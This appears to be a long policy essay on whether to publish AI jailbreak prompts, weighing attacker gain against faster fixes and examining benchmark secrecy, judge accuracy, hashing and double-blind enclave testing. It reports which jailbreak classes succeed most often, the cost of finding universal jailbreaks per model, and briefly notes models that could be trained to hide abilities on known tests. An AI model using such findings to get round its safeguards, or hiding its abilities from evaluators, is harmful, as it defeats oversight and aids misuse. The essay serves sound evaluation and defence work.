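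They argue that publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other. They do not accept the related excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Each researcher should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Publication also does less good if defenders would have found the weakness without help, which is more likely at a large technology company.

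Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A research insight mainly helps skilled people who had nearly discovered it, whereas code mainly helps less skilled people, since experts could write their own. A finished attack prompt extends the zone to complete beginners, because anyone can paste text into a chatbot.

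Publishing an attack protects people only if a fix exists and reaches them. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's master-key system.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which are usually harder to change than software. This reason applies only partly to jailbreaks. If a company runs the model itself, a jailbreak is more like a software flaw, because one fix reaches every user. A jailbreak of an open-weight model is more like a flaw in a physical lock, because each copy has to be fixed separately.

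### A simple calculation

Shevlane and Dafoe give no formula, but their factors fit into a short one:

net effect of release = N × u × h × [(1 − c) × T − c × D]

- N is the number of would-be attackers.
- c is the share of them who would have the attack without the publication.
- u is the share who are able to use it.
- h is the number of extra harmful answers each of those gets per day while the attack works.
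- T is the number of days the attack keeps working after publication.
- D is the number of days by which publication brings the fix forward.

The first term in the brackets is the misuse that publication adds by giving the attack to people who would not otherwise have had it. The second is the misuse that publication prevents because people who already had the attack lose it sooner. If the result is positive, publication increases misuse overall.

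Here are two cases with invented numbers. In the first, a company patches its hosted model five days after an attack is published. Without publication, it would have taken 95 days to notice the problem. In the second, people keep using an open-weight model for two years and nobody ever fixes their copies.

| | Hosted model, patched in days | Open-weight model, never patched |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
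| Share who have the attack anyway (c) | 20% | 20% |
| Share able to use it (u) | 50% | 50% |
| Extra harmful answers per attacker per day (h) | 1 | 1 |
| Days it works after publication (T) | 5 | 730 |
| Days by which the fix comes sooner (D) | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful answers added | 2,000 | 292,000 |
| Harmful answers prevented | 9,000 | 0 |
| Net effect | −7,000 | +292,000 |

Publication reduces misuse of the hosted model even though 80% of the attackers learn the attack from it. With the open-weight model, D is zero, so publication can't reduce misuse. Its supporters can claim at most that the increase is small, because nearly everyone already has the attack or because the model answers harmful requests anyway. For example, Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to over half of plain requests in the tests by Hong and colleagues.

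The figure of 292,000 is probably too high even if its assumptions hold, because other attackers might have discovered and spread the attack without its publication. If they would have done so within six months, publication caused at most the 72,000 harmful answers from the first 180 days.

The calculation for the hosted model compares publication with silence, but a group can also tell the company privately. Suppose the company then takes eight days to fix the model, instead of the five it takes after publication. A private report prevents 8,700 harmful answers and adds none, which beats the net 7,000 from publication. If the company ignores the report, the report prevents none, but the group could publish after 30 days and would still prevent a net 4,000. So the case for publishing attacks on hosted models depends heavily on how often companies ignore private reports.

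The formula assumes that people who find an attack themselves are no better at using it than people who read about it, which probably understates the benefit of a quick fix. It also assumes that a fix stops the attack completely. Like Shevlane and Dafoe's account, it leaves out benefits other than security, such as letting outsiders check a benchmark's results.

### What public attacks can do to current models

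Publishing one more attack of a familiar kind would do little harm if public techniques no longer worked. The results of MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 are a partial test of whether they still work, since all its attacks come from known classes.

Maple and colleagues picked 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. They favoured requests that most of 12 systems handled safely in a trial but at least two did not. Across the eight open-weight systems in the benchmark, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. Both figures are rough, because the judge often flagged safe answers as unsafe.

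The attacks increased unsafe responses by an average of 7.57 percentage points, but results varied widely between systems. The increase was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses with the attacks than without them. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which.

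The attacks made the most difference for requests that systems usually refuse. The share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. It fell slightly for sexual content, which systems often produced without an attack.

An average over all attacks also understates what an attacker can do, because an attacker can choose the most effective ones. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format drew them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks and several other kinds drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely more often than plain requests. An attacker who knows which public attacks still work therefore has a large advantage over one who knows only that they exist.

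FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference more directly. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, built another 500 with an expert's guidance, and tried both sets on four leading commercial models. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

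| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance raised the hit rate from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The experts concentrated on a small set of effective techniques and left out those that did nothing or weakened an attack, but they did not discover new kinds of weakness. Knowing which techniques to use is much the same knowledge as the shortlist of attacks and settings that MLCommons keeps secret, so the result is some evidence that publishing such a shortlist would save attackers effort.

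The value of that saving depends on the target. An attacker who could already spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok gains very little from reading about another. A published jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 would be worth far more. The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and building one would cost extra.

The zeros for Claude and GPT do not rule out a universal jailbreak, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

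Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote public prompts before using them, keeping the underlying technique, because they expect developers to have blocked the exact wording of any prompt that circulates widely. If they are right, attackers will after a while gain much less from copying published prompts directly, but can still learn the techniques from them.

The leaderboard is also awkward for supporters of open release, because it shows that some developers don't repair weaknesses even when publication gives them the chance. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. All four developers could read about the same attacks and defences, but only two had used them well enough to pass. None of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that experts had found in Grok 4.3 remained in Grok 4.5, but every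 other domain had about as many as before, or more.

### How many examples a developer needs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that jailbreaks take a long time to fix. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five defense methods on six kinds of jailbreak. Each method is meant to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

For the best defense, Peng and colleagues took one successful example of each kind of jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at different harmful requests. They used these imitations and harmless requests to retrain a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model. They then measured how often new jailbreaks got through to GPT-4o and two small open models.

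Attacks of the same kind succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Peng and colleagues also tried altered versions that the filter had not seen, such as Morse code after training on simpler ciphers, and these succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests, but the test may understate this increase because the harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

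These results suggest that a developer can often repair a hosted model quickly. But the altered attacks came from a prepared test set, and an attacker who could keep probing the retrained filter might do better. Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer eventually notices successful jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter.

The study supports fast fixes but weakens one argument for publishing attack prompts. If one example of each kind of attack is enough to train a good filter, an evaluation group can send the developer a few prompts and keep the hundreds of others private. Other researchers building defences would still need examples, but they might not need many either.

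### Evidence from software

Studies of software flaws have measured how publication affects both vendors and attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster. They also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had good contacts with vendors and they valued its analysis.

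Mitra and Ransbotham, in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared attacks on software flaws after full disclosure and after limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. Ransbotham and Mitra point out in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016) that these attacks also ended sooner.

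So publication helped both attackers and defenders, and its net effect depended on which it helped more. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak brought the fix forward by 29 days. By the formula above, if the attack kept working for five days after publication, misuse would fall as long as at least 15% of attackers already had the attack before it was published. If it kept working for a year, at least 93% would need to have had it already.

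The 29-day figure is only a rough guide. The data are old, covering 2001 to 2003 according to The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). People also choose which flaws to publish, so published flaws may differ from private ones in ways that affect how fast vendors patch them. The figure also describes software patches, which usually remove the flaw, whereas a new filter meant to block a jailbreak may miss a reworded version.

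In its account of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic endorses the traditional view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. But in a footnote to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it says that software flaws are generally easier to discover and patch than jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are harder to discover, fewer attackers will already know a given one when it is published, and if they are harder to patch, it will keep working for longer afterwards. Both weaken the case for publishing jailbreaks, compared with software flaws.

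### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models because of a dispute over how much one jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use. On 12 June, the United States government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

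Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but they had given it only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration the company had seen, this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

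Eighteen days later, Anthropic gave a fuller and slightly more worrying account. Researchers at Amazon had written the report that reached the government. Their technique had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic said that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

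Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

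Outside accounts do little to settle how serious the jailbreak was. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it "alleged" and "narrow". SecurityWeek reported a separate claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the screenshots showed a jailbreak of its safety systems.

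If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a weaker model, and publishing it would have done little direct harm. The episode also shows that a company can respond to a jailbreak within three weeks, though few companies will have as strong a reason to act quickly.

### Scoring how much a jailbreak adds

Anthropic said that the dispute had shown the need for a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July 2026 it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

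- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total score puts a jailbreak at one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is.

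Assessors can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if no fix is likely soon, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with other open findings. The ban on lowering the level would stop a developer from reducing a high score afterwards, but not from initially giving low scores on the four axes.

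Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find Log4Shell at that time, when the example assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. If the same jailbreak got a model to find it today, the model's behaviour would be the same, but the gain would be zero and the level CJS-0, because attackers could now find the flaw with any security scanner.

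The scale is useful for thinking about publication, but a low score doesn't by itself make a jailbreak safe to publish. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, which makes it more urgent to fix, but publishing it again does little harm. One that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero for discoverability, and publishing it would raise that score. An evaluation group can better judge whether to publish by scoring the jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if it were public. The difference roughly measures the risk that publication adds.

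The scale also rates the capability gain from jailbreaks that help only novices as low. This may be reasonable for cyberattacks, where many tools are already available. It would be poorly suited to biological weapons, where the main worry may be a novice who gains an expert's knowledge.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the share of attackers who already have an attack before anyone publishes it. Developers could estimate this by searching their records for earlier uses of a newly reported jailbreak. Anthropic keeps customer data for Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it might be able to search about a month back.

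A controlled trial would be better still. An evaluation group could report 40 comparable jailbreaks to the affected developers, wait for the fixes, and then publish a random half. Over the next six months, the developers would count how often people tried each jailbreak or a close variant, and how often they succeeded. If people tried the published half no more often than the unpublished half, publication would have added little. If successful variants of the published half multiplied, that would be evidence for the critics of release. For safety, the trial would have to leave out jailbreaks that also work on open-weight models.

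Researchers could measure the value of a finished prompt without publishing anything. They could give some novices a public taxonomy of attacks and others a set of working prompts, then compare how long each group took to jailbreak a test model. FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert-guided attacks is the closest existing test, but it used an automated search, which only roughly approximates a novice.

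Few studies like these exist, mainly because only developers can see how people use their hosted models. Developers have little reason to reveal how often their safeguards fail, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's independent clearinghouse, which would publish such figures, is still a proposal. People who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no central record, so there is the least evidence where a mistaken release would do the most lasting harm. Even complete records would include only the harmful answers, not the attacks that people went on to carry out. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that a study could run for years without observing a case, and it would still provide little evidence about how bad the worst case could be.

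## Whether results from secret tests can be trusted

Secrecy affects whether people can believe a benchmark's results, so evaluation groups would disagree about it even if nobody ever misused a published attack. A model may score well on a public test because it was trained on that test. If the test is secret, a bad score may come from a testing mistake that outsiders can't see.

### How long public tests stay useful

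*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rates how well 26 popular benchmarks guard against becoming unreliable. Using the benchmarks' public documentation, it identifies 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. In its scoring system, BenchRisk, each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1 and falls with every precaution the benchmark's makers have taken. A benchmark earns points for the risk its precautions remove.

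For example, the team gave a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like. AILuminate restricts this, and the team judged that the restriction cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk, which is severity times likelihood, falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.56 points for the reduction.

BenchRisk's longevity score covers the ways a benchmark loses value over time, such as when developers train on it. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100. ARC-AGI-Private, a hidden set of reasoning puzzles used in competitions, scored 52, while its public counterpart scored 9. The other 23 benchmarks scored between 0 and 28, and six of them scored 0.

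Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk as finding that most public benchmarks have "near-zero longevity". Longevity here is a rating of precautions, not a measured lifespan. Secrecy is one of the main precautions, so secret benchmarks were bound to score well. McGregor and colleagues also compared their BenchRisk ratings with how quickly models had improved on seven of the benchmarks. Progress was slowest on ARC-AGI-Private, but they call the sample far too small to support a conclusion.

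There are other reasons for caution. Neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench was among the 26 benchmarks. Five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.53). At least one of them had also worked on AILuminate, which scored highest. The team also plans to let benchmark makers rate themselves without providing evidence, so a high score for secrecy could depend on the makers' own claims.

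More direct evidence shows that developers' training data often includes test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of this in about half of 31 models. It also cites 2026 research showing that the resulting boost to scores grows with the amount of leaked material and the size of the model.

### Comparing published prompts with hidden ones

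A group can detect training on test prompts by writing one large collection, splitting it at random, and publishing only half. At first, a model should do about equally well on both halves. If a later model does much better on the published half, its developer has probably trained on it, deliberately or by accident.

Here is an invented example with 500 prompts in each half:

| | Unsafe responses to published prompts | Unsafe responses to hidden prompts | Gap |
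|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 13% | 14% | 1 point |
| Model trained after publication | 4% | 14% | 10 points |

The newer model looks much safer on the published prompts but is no safer on the hidden ones. If the hidden prompts were simply harder, the older model would also show a large gap between the two sets. With 500 prompts in each half, the newer model's gap has a standard error (the typical size of the error from testing a limited number of prompts) of about 1.8 points. With only 24 in each half, the standard error would be about 8 points, and a gap of 10 could easily be due to chance.

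Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe a 2023 comparison that split problems by publication date instead of at random. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, but none of ten recent ones. The recent problems might have been harder, but such a large difference suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the older ones.

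Jailbreak benchmarks need a more careful split, because the same template can appear in many prompts. If the published and hidden halves share ten templates, a developer can block those ten and do well on both halves, with no gap between the scores. The group therefore has to hide whole templates, and preferably whole kinds of attack. Testing on hidden kinds of attack would also show whether a repair, such as the filter that Peng and colleagues trained, works on unfamiliar ones.

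MLCommons will soon be able to test whether developers have trained on the requests in AILuminate's practice set. Maple and colleagues took the plain requests for version 1.0 from that set, and they plan to use AILuminate's hidden official set for version 1.1. They could run the same attacks with requests from both sets and compare the results.

Developers can game a benchmark even when its prompts are hidden, by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues describe how one leading developer did this with 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 4 points too high, even if the questions stay secret. A secret benchmark therefore needs a limit on attempts, or a rule that developers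 must publish all their results.

### Secret questions, public design

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer keys and the scoring rules. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues base their case for private content mostly on economic theory. In the models they review, a developer decides how to spend its effort after learning how the evaluator will reward it. If the developer knows the exact test, it may do best by preparing for it. Unknown questions give it more reason to improve generally. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that these conclusions depend on the models' assumptions, and that openness can be better when developers respond to it with real improvements.

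They also compare five existing tests. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, comes closest to what they recommend. Its current questions are secret, but the College Board publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Stanford publishes both the content and the design of its HELM benchmark, which makes it easy to check but also easy to train on. Scale AI keeps the questions for its SEAL leaderboards private and reveals little about how the tests are designed. The researchers rate SEAL lower for trust, partly because a company can have a commercial interest in the results.

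Truong and colleagues point out that the comparison with exams has limits. A student remembers a few questions at most, whereas a company that runs its own model can keep a copy of every prompt an evaluator sends. These five cases illustrate the recommendation but don't test it. Nobody has shown that people who see only a benchmark's design can reliably tell a good secret test from a bad one.

### What outsiders can check in the MLCommons results

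By this standard, MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is fairly open. MLCommons has published its rubric, its taxonomy and how it chose the systems. It ranked open models by downloads over the previous month and took the most popular, with at most one from each company in each of two size classes. An outsider with the same download figures could check the list.

Outsiders can check some of the arithmetic too. Without an attack, eight systems were each given 24 requests for each type of harm, which makes 192 responses per type. All eleven published baseline rates correspond to a whole number of responses out of 192. Those numbers add up to 234 out of 2,112, or 11.08%, which matches the overall figure that Maple and colleagues report. The match is reassuring about their calculations, but the counts also show how little data some of the rates rest on. The 1.56% baseline for violent crime, for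 example, represents three of the 192 responses.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page by an international network of evaluators, recommends giving readers enough detail to understand and trust the results. The precision of version 1.0's rates and the frequency of its judge's errors are the hardest things to determine from the public record.

### Why reusing requests adds less than it seems

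The standard error of a simple percentage is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the percentage written as a fraction, and n is the number of independent observations. At the benchmark's overall unsafe rate of 18.65%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 24 observations and about 2.4 with 264.

Both figures matter for one system's score on one type of harm. MLCommons had only 24 requests for each type of harm but counted eleven attacks, which makes 264 responses if it sent every request through every attack. Treating those responses as independent gives the reassuring 2.4 points.

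The results are not independent, because each request appears in eleven versions. A request that a system firmly refuses is likely to fail under most attacks, and one that it barely resists may succeed under many. In the extreme case, where a system responds the same way to all eleven versions of each request, the ten extra versions add no information, and the standard error is 8 points.

The truth is somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of observations like this:

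effective n = total responses ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of responses per request, and ρ (rho) is how similar those responses tend to be, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ were 0.2, the 264 responses would give as much information as 88 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 4.2 points. A system with a measured rate of 18.65% could easily have a true rate of 11% or 26%. MLCommons was right not to publish scores this detailed without margins of error.

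A system's rate across all eleven types of harm is based on 264 requests and up to 2,904 responses, so its standard error is between 0.7 and 2.4 points, again depending on ρ. MLCommons could calculate ρ from its records and publish it without revealing any prompts.

Testing more requests would not make up for having few attacks. The average success rates of the different kinds of attack ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%, so another selection of eleven could have produced a noticeably different overall rate. MLCommons also did not pick the requests at random, so the standard errors here cover only the variation expected from drawing similar requests by the same method.

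### Error rates that do not fit the results

Maple and colleagues tested their judge on 859 responses that people had labelled. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If t is the share of responses that are really unsafe, a judge with those error rates would flag:

flagged share = 0.836 × t + 0.379 × (1 − t) = 0.379 + 0.457 × t

If every response were safe, the judge would still flag 37.9% of them, so the result can't be lower than that. Yet in the benchmark it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks. To get 18.65% from the formula, the share of unsafe responses would have to be −42%. Even the most successful kind of attack, at 35.7%, is below the minimum. Maple and colleagues don't make this comparison, but anyone can make it from their published figures.

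The judge's error rates in the benchmark must therefore have differed from those in the test. If it flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in the benchmark, more than half of all responses must have been unsafe, and the judge must have missed at least 81% of them. It is much more likely that the judge flagged a smaller share of safe responses than in the test. If it still missed 16.4% of unsafe responses, it flagged at most 18.65% of the safe ones, and the true unsafe rate could be anything from 0% to about 22%.

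The most likely explanation is that the 859 labelled responses were harder to judge than those in the benchmark. A plain refusal is easier to recognise as safe than a long, safe answer to a disguised request. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of plain refusals and 50% of other safe responses. If a quarter of the safe responses in the labelled set were plain refusals, the judge's false-alarm rate on that set would be 38%. If three quarters of the safe responses in the benchmark were plain refusals, the rate would fall to 14%. The true unsafe rate in the benchmark would then be about 7%, and about 70% of the responses the judge flagged would be safe.

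These numbers are invented, but the labelled responses did differ from the benchmark's. The labelled set came from 15 requests and 12 systems, while the benchmark used 264 requests and eight systems. Maple and colleagues found that the human labels varied more with the system that produced the response than with the person labelling it. The labelled set also lacked two attacks that MLCommons added later, so at least one of the eleven attacks in the results had no labelled examples.

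The reported error rates could also be wrong. The contradiction would disappear if 37.9% were the share of flagged responses that were safe, rather than the share of safe responses that the judge flagged. But the paper's wording is clear and gives no sign of a mix-up.

MLCommons used the same labelled responses to choose the judge and to help measure its accuracy. A judge chosen because it did best on one set of examples usually does worse on new ones, so it probably makes slightly more errors in the benchmark than it did when tested.

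MLCommons could resolve most of this by publishing a table of counts from the labelled set, showing how often the judge agreed with the human labels on refusals and on other responses, by system and kind of attack. Labelling 300 randomly chosen responses from the benchmark itself would be better still, and would estimate the false-alarm rate to within a few points, enough to distinguish 14% from 38%. Under Truong and colleagues' division, this evidence about whether the test works is part of the design and should be public.

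MLCommons's grades depend on whether the judge is equally accurate for different systems. MLCommons divides each system's unsafe rate by that of a reference system, and argues that errors common to both partly cancel out, but they would not cancel if one system's safe responses were harder to judge. Suppose two systems each give unsafe responses 5% of the time, and the judge catches about 83% of those. The reference system refuses bluntly, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe responses. The other system explains itself at length, and the judge wrongly flags 25% of its safe responses. The measured unsafe rates are then 8.9% and 27.9%, a ratio of 3.1. The second system would be graded "Poor", the grade MLCommons gives to any system with a ratio of 3 or more, although both systems are equally safe.

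### What an auditor can add

Auditors authorised to see MLCommons's withheld records should find version 1.0 easier to check than most secret tests, because all eight systems are open models. They could rerun a sample of the attacks on a private machine and compare the results without sending a prompt to any developer. They could also read the prompts to see whether the testers had carried out each attack properly, which published statistics cannot show.

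An audit asks readers to trust the auditor instead of the evaluator, so it helps only if the auditor is more independent. Such auditors can be hard to find in a small field. McGregor, for example, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing of AI, but he also co-wrote version 1.0. People like him have useful expertise, but they shouldn't be the only ones to check the benchmark.

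Auditors also can't show the public the evidence for their conclusions, but they can publish what they examined, how many responses they relabelled, how often they disagreed with the judge, who paid them, and whether MLCommons could edit their report. A bare statement that an auditor approved the benchmark would be much less useful. An audit goes out of date when the evaluator changes the prompts or the judge.

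### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the file or find a different file with the same one. An evaluation group can use this to commit itself to a secret test, much as Schwarz offers to do for his transcripts:

1. The group adds a long random number to the file of prompts and calculates the hash.
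2. It publishes the hash before testing any system, in a place where it can't change the date.
3. After the test, it gives an auditor the file and the random number.
4. The auditor recalculates the hash and checks that it matches.

The random number prevents a developer from confirming a guess about the file's contents. Without it, a developer who suspected that the file contained only a particular short prompt could hash that prompt and look for a match. This would be a serious weakness if the group published a separate hash for each prompt.

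If the revealed file matches the published hash, it has not changed since the group published that hash, so the group can't have dropped prompts after seeing that a favoured company did badly on them. A match doesn't prove that the group used this file in the test, that the attacks were good, that the judge was accurate or that nobody leaked the prompts. A dishonest group could also publish hashes of several files and later reveal only the file with the most convenient results. To prevent this, groups should announce in advance how many files they have hashed and what each is for.

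If the group hashed each prompt separately with its own random number, it could reveal a few prompts and keep the rest secret. If 10% of 264 prompts were defective, an outsider who checked 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one defective prompt. The group would have to retire any prompt it revealed publicly, and it might have to exclude the most dangerous ones from the draw, which would make the check less convincing.

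### Replacing the prompts

Another remedy is to write new prompts for every round of testing, so that developers who train on the old prompts still haven't seen the new ones. Maple and colleagues note that Jailbreak Distillation, a method that Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues published in 2025, regenerates jailbreak prompts for this purpose. Testers could also publish old prompts that are no longer dangerous, so that outsiders could check past results.

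New prompts make it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose a company's model gives unsafe responses to 20% of the attacks in one edition of a benchmark and 12% in the next. The model may be safer, or the new attacks may be weaker. Testers can check by running both editions on an open model that has not changed. If that model's rate falls from 20% to 13%, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from weaker attacks.

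Regenerated prompts may also resemble each other. If the same program generates every edition, a developer can learn its patterns from the old prompts and train a model to do well on new ones without making it resist other attacks. Keeping the program secret would make this harder and would also keep the program from attackers.

### Testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets

An evaluator who tests a company's model through the internet normally has to send the company the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google has relied on contracts and on systems that keep no record of prompts to protect them. These measures depend on trust, and Trask and colleagues warn that prompts could still leak into training by accident. The company could instead give the evaluator its model's weights, but companies rarely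 want to do this.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which neither the developer nor the testers had to reveal their secrets to the other. It used a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, supplied the program that coordinated the test. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own private prompts.

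The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. One side starts the enclave on a cloud service. The chip produces a signed hash of the software inside it.
2. Each side checks the hash against the software it has agreed to.
3. Google sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list that can't send data out.
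5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. AVERI's staff judged the responses to its prompts. In a 2024 rehearsal, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset), so the 2026 trial was the first in which both sides had real secrets.

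*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building similar protections into AI chips, gives another reason to hide tests from developers. A developer who knows the tasks could train a model to hide its abilities on them, or to behave safely only on them.

The trial's guarantees were weaker than those of the full design. Google's code included proprietary parts that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders would normally confirm what a hash refers to by rebuilding the software and getting an identical copy, but they can't do this for some of the enclave's system software. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

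That last weakness matters because Google owned both the computers and the model in this trial. An enclave is designed to protect its users from the owner of the computers, and here that owner was also the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Using another company's cloud and an independent verification service would make the arrangement more convincing, though Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

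The trial ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models would need an enclave that spans many machines, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. They estimate the computing overhead at under 5% and found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

The report on the trial contains no safety scores, so it shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is. The procedure also does not confirm that the enclave holds the same weights as the model Google's customers use. A company could in principle submit a safer version for testing, and the product may have extra filters that the enclave lacks.

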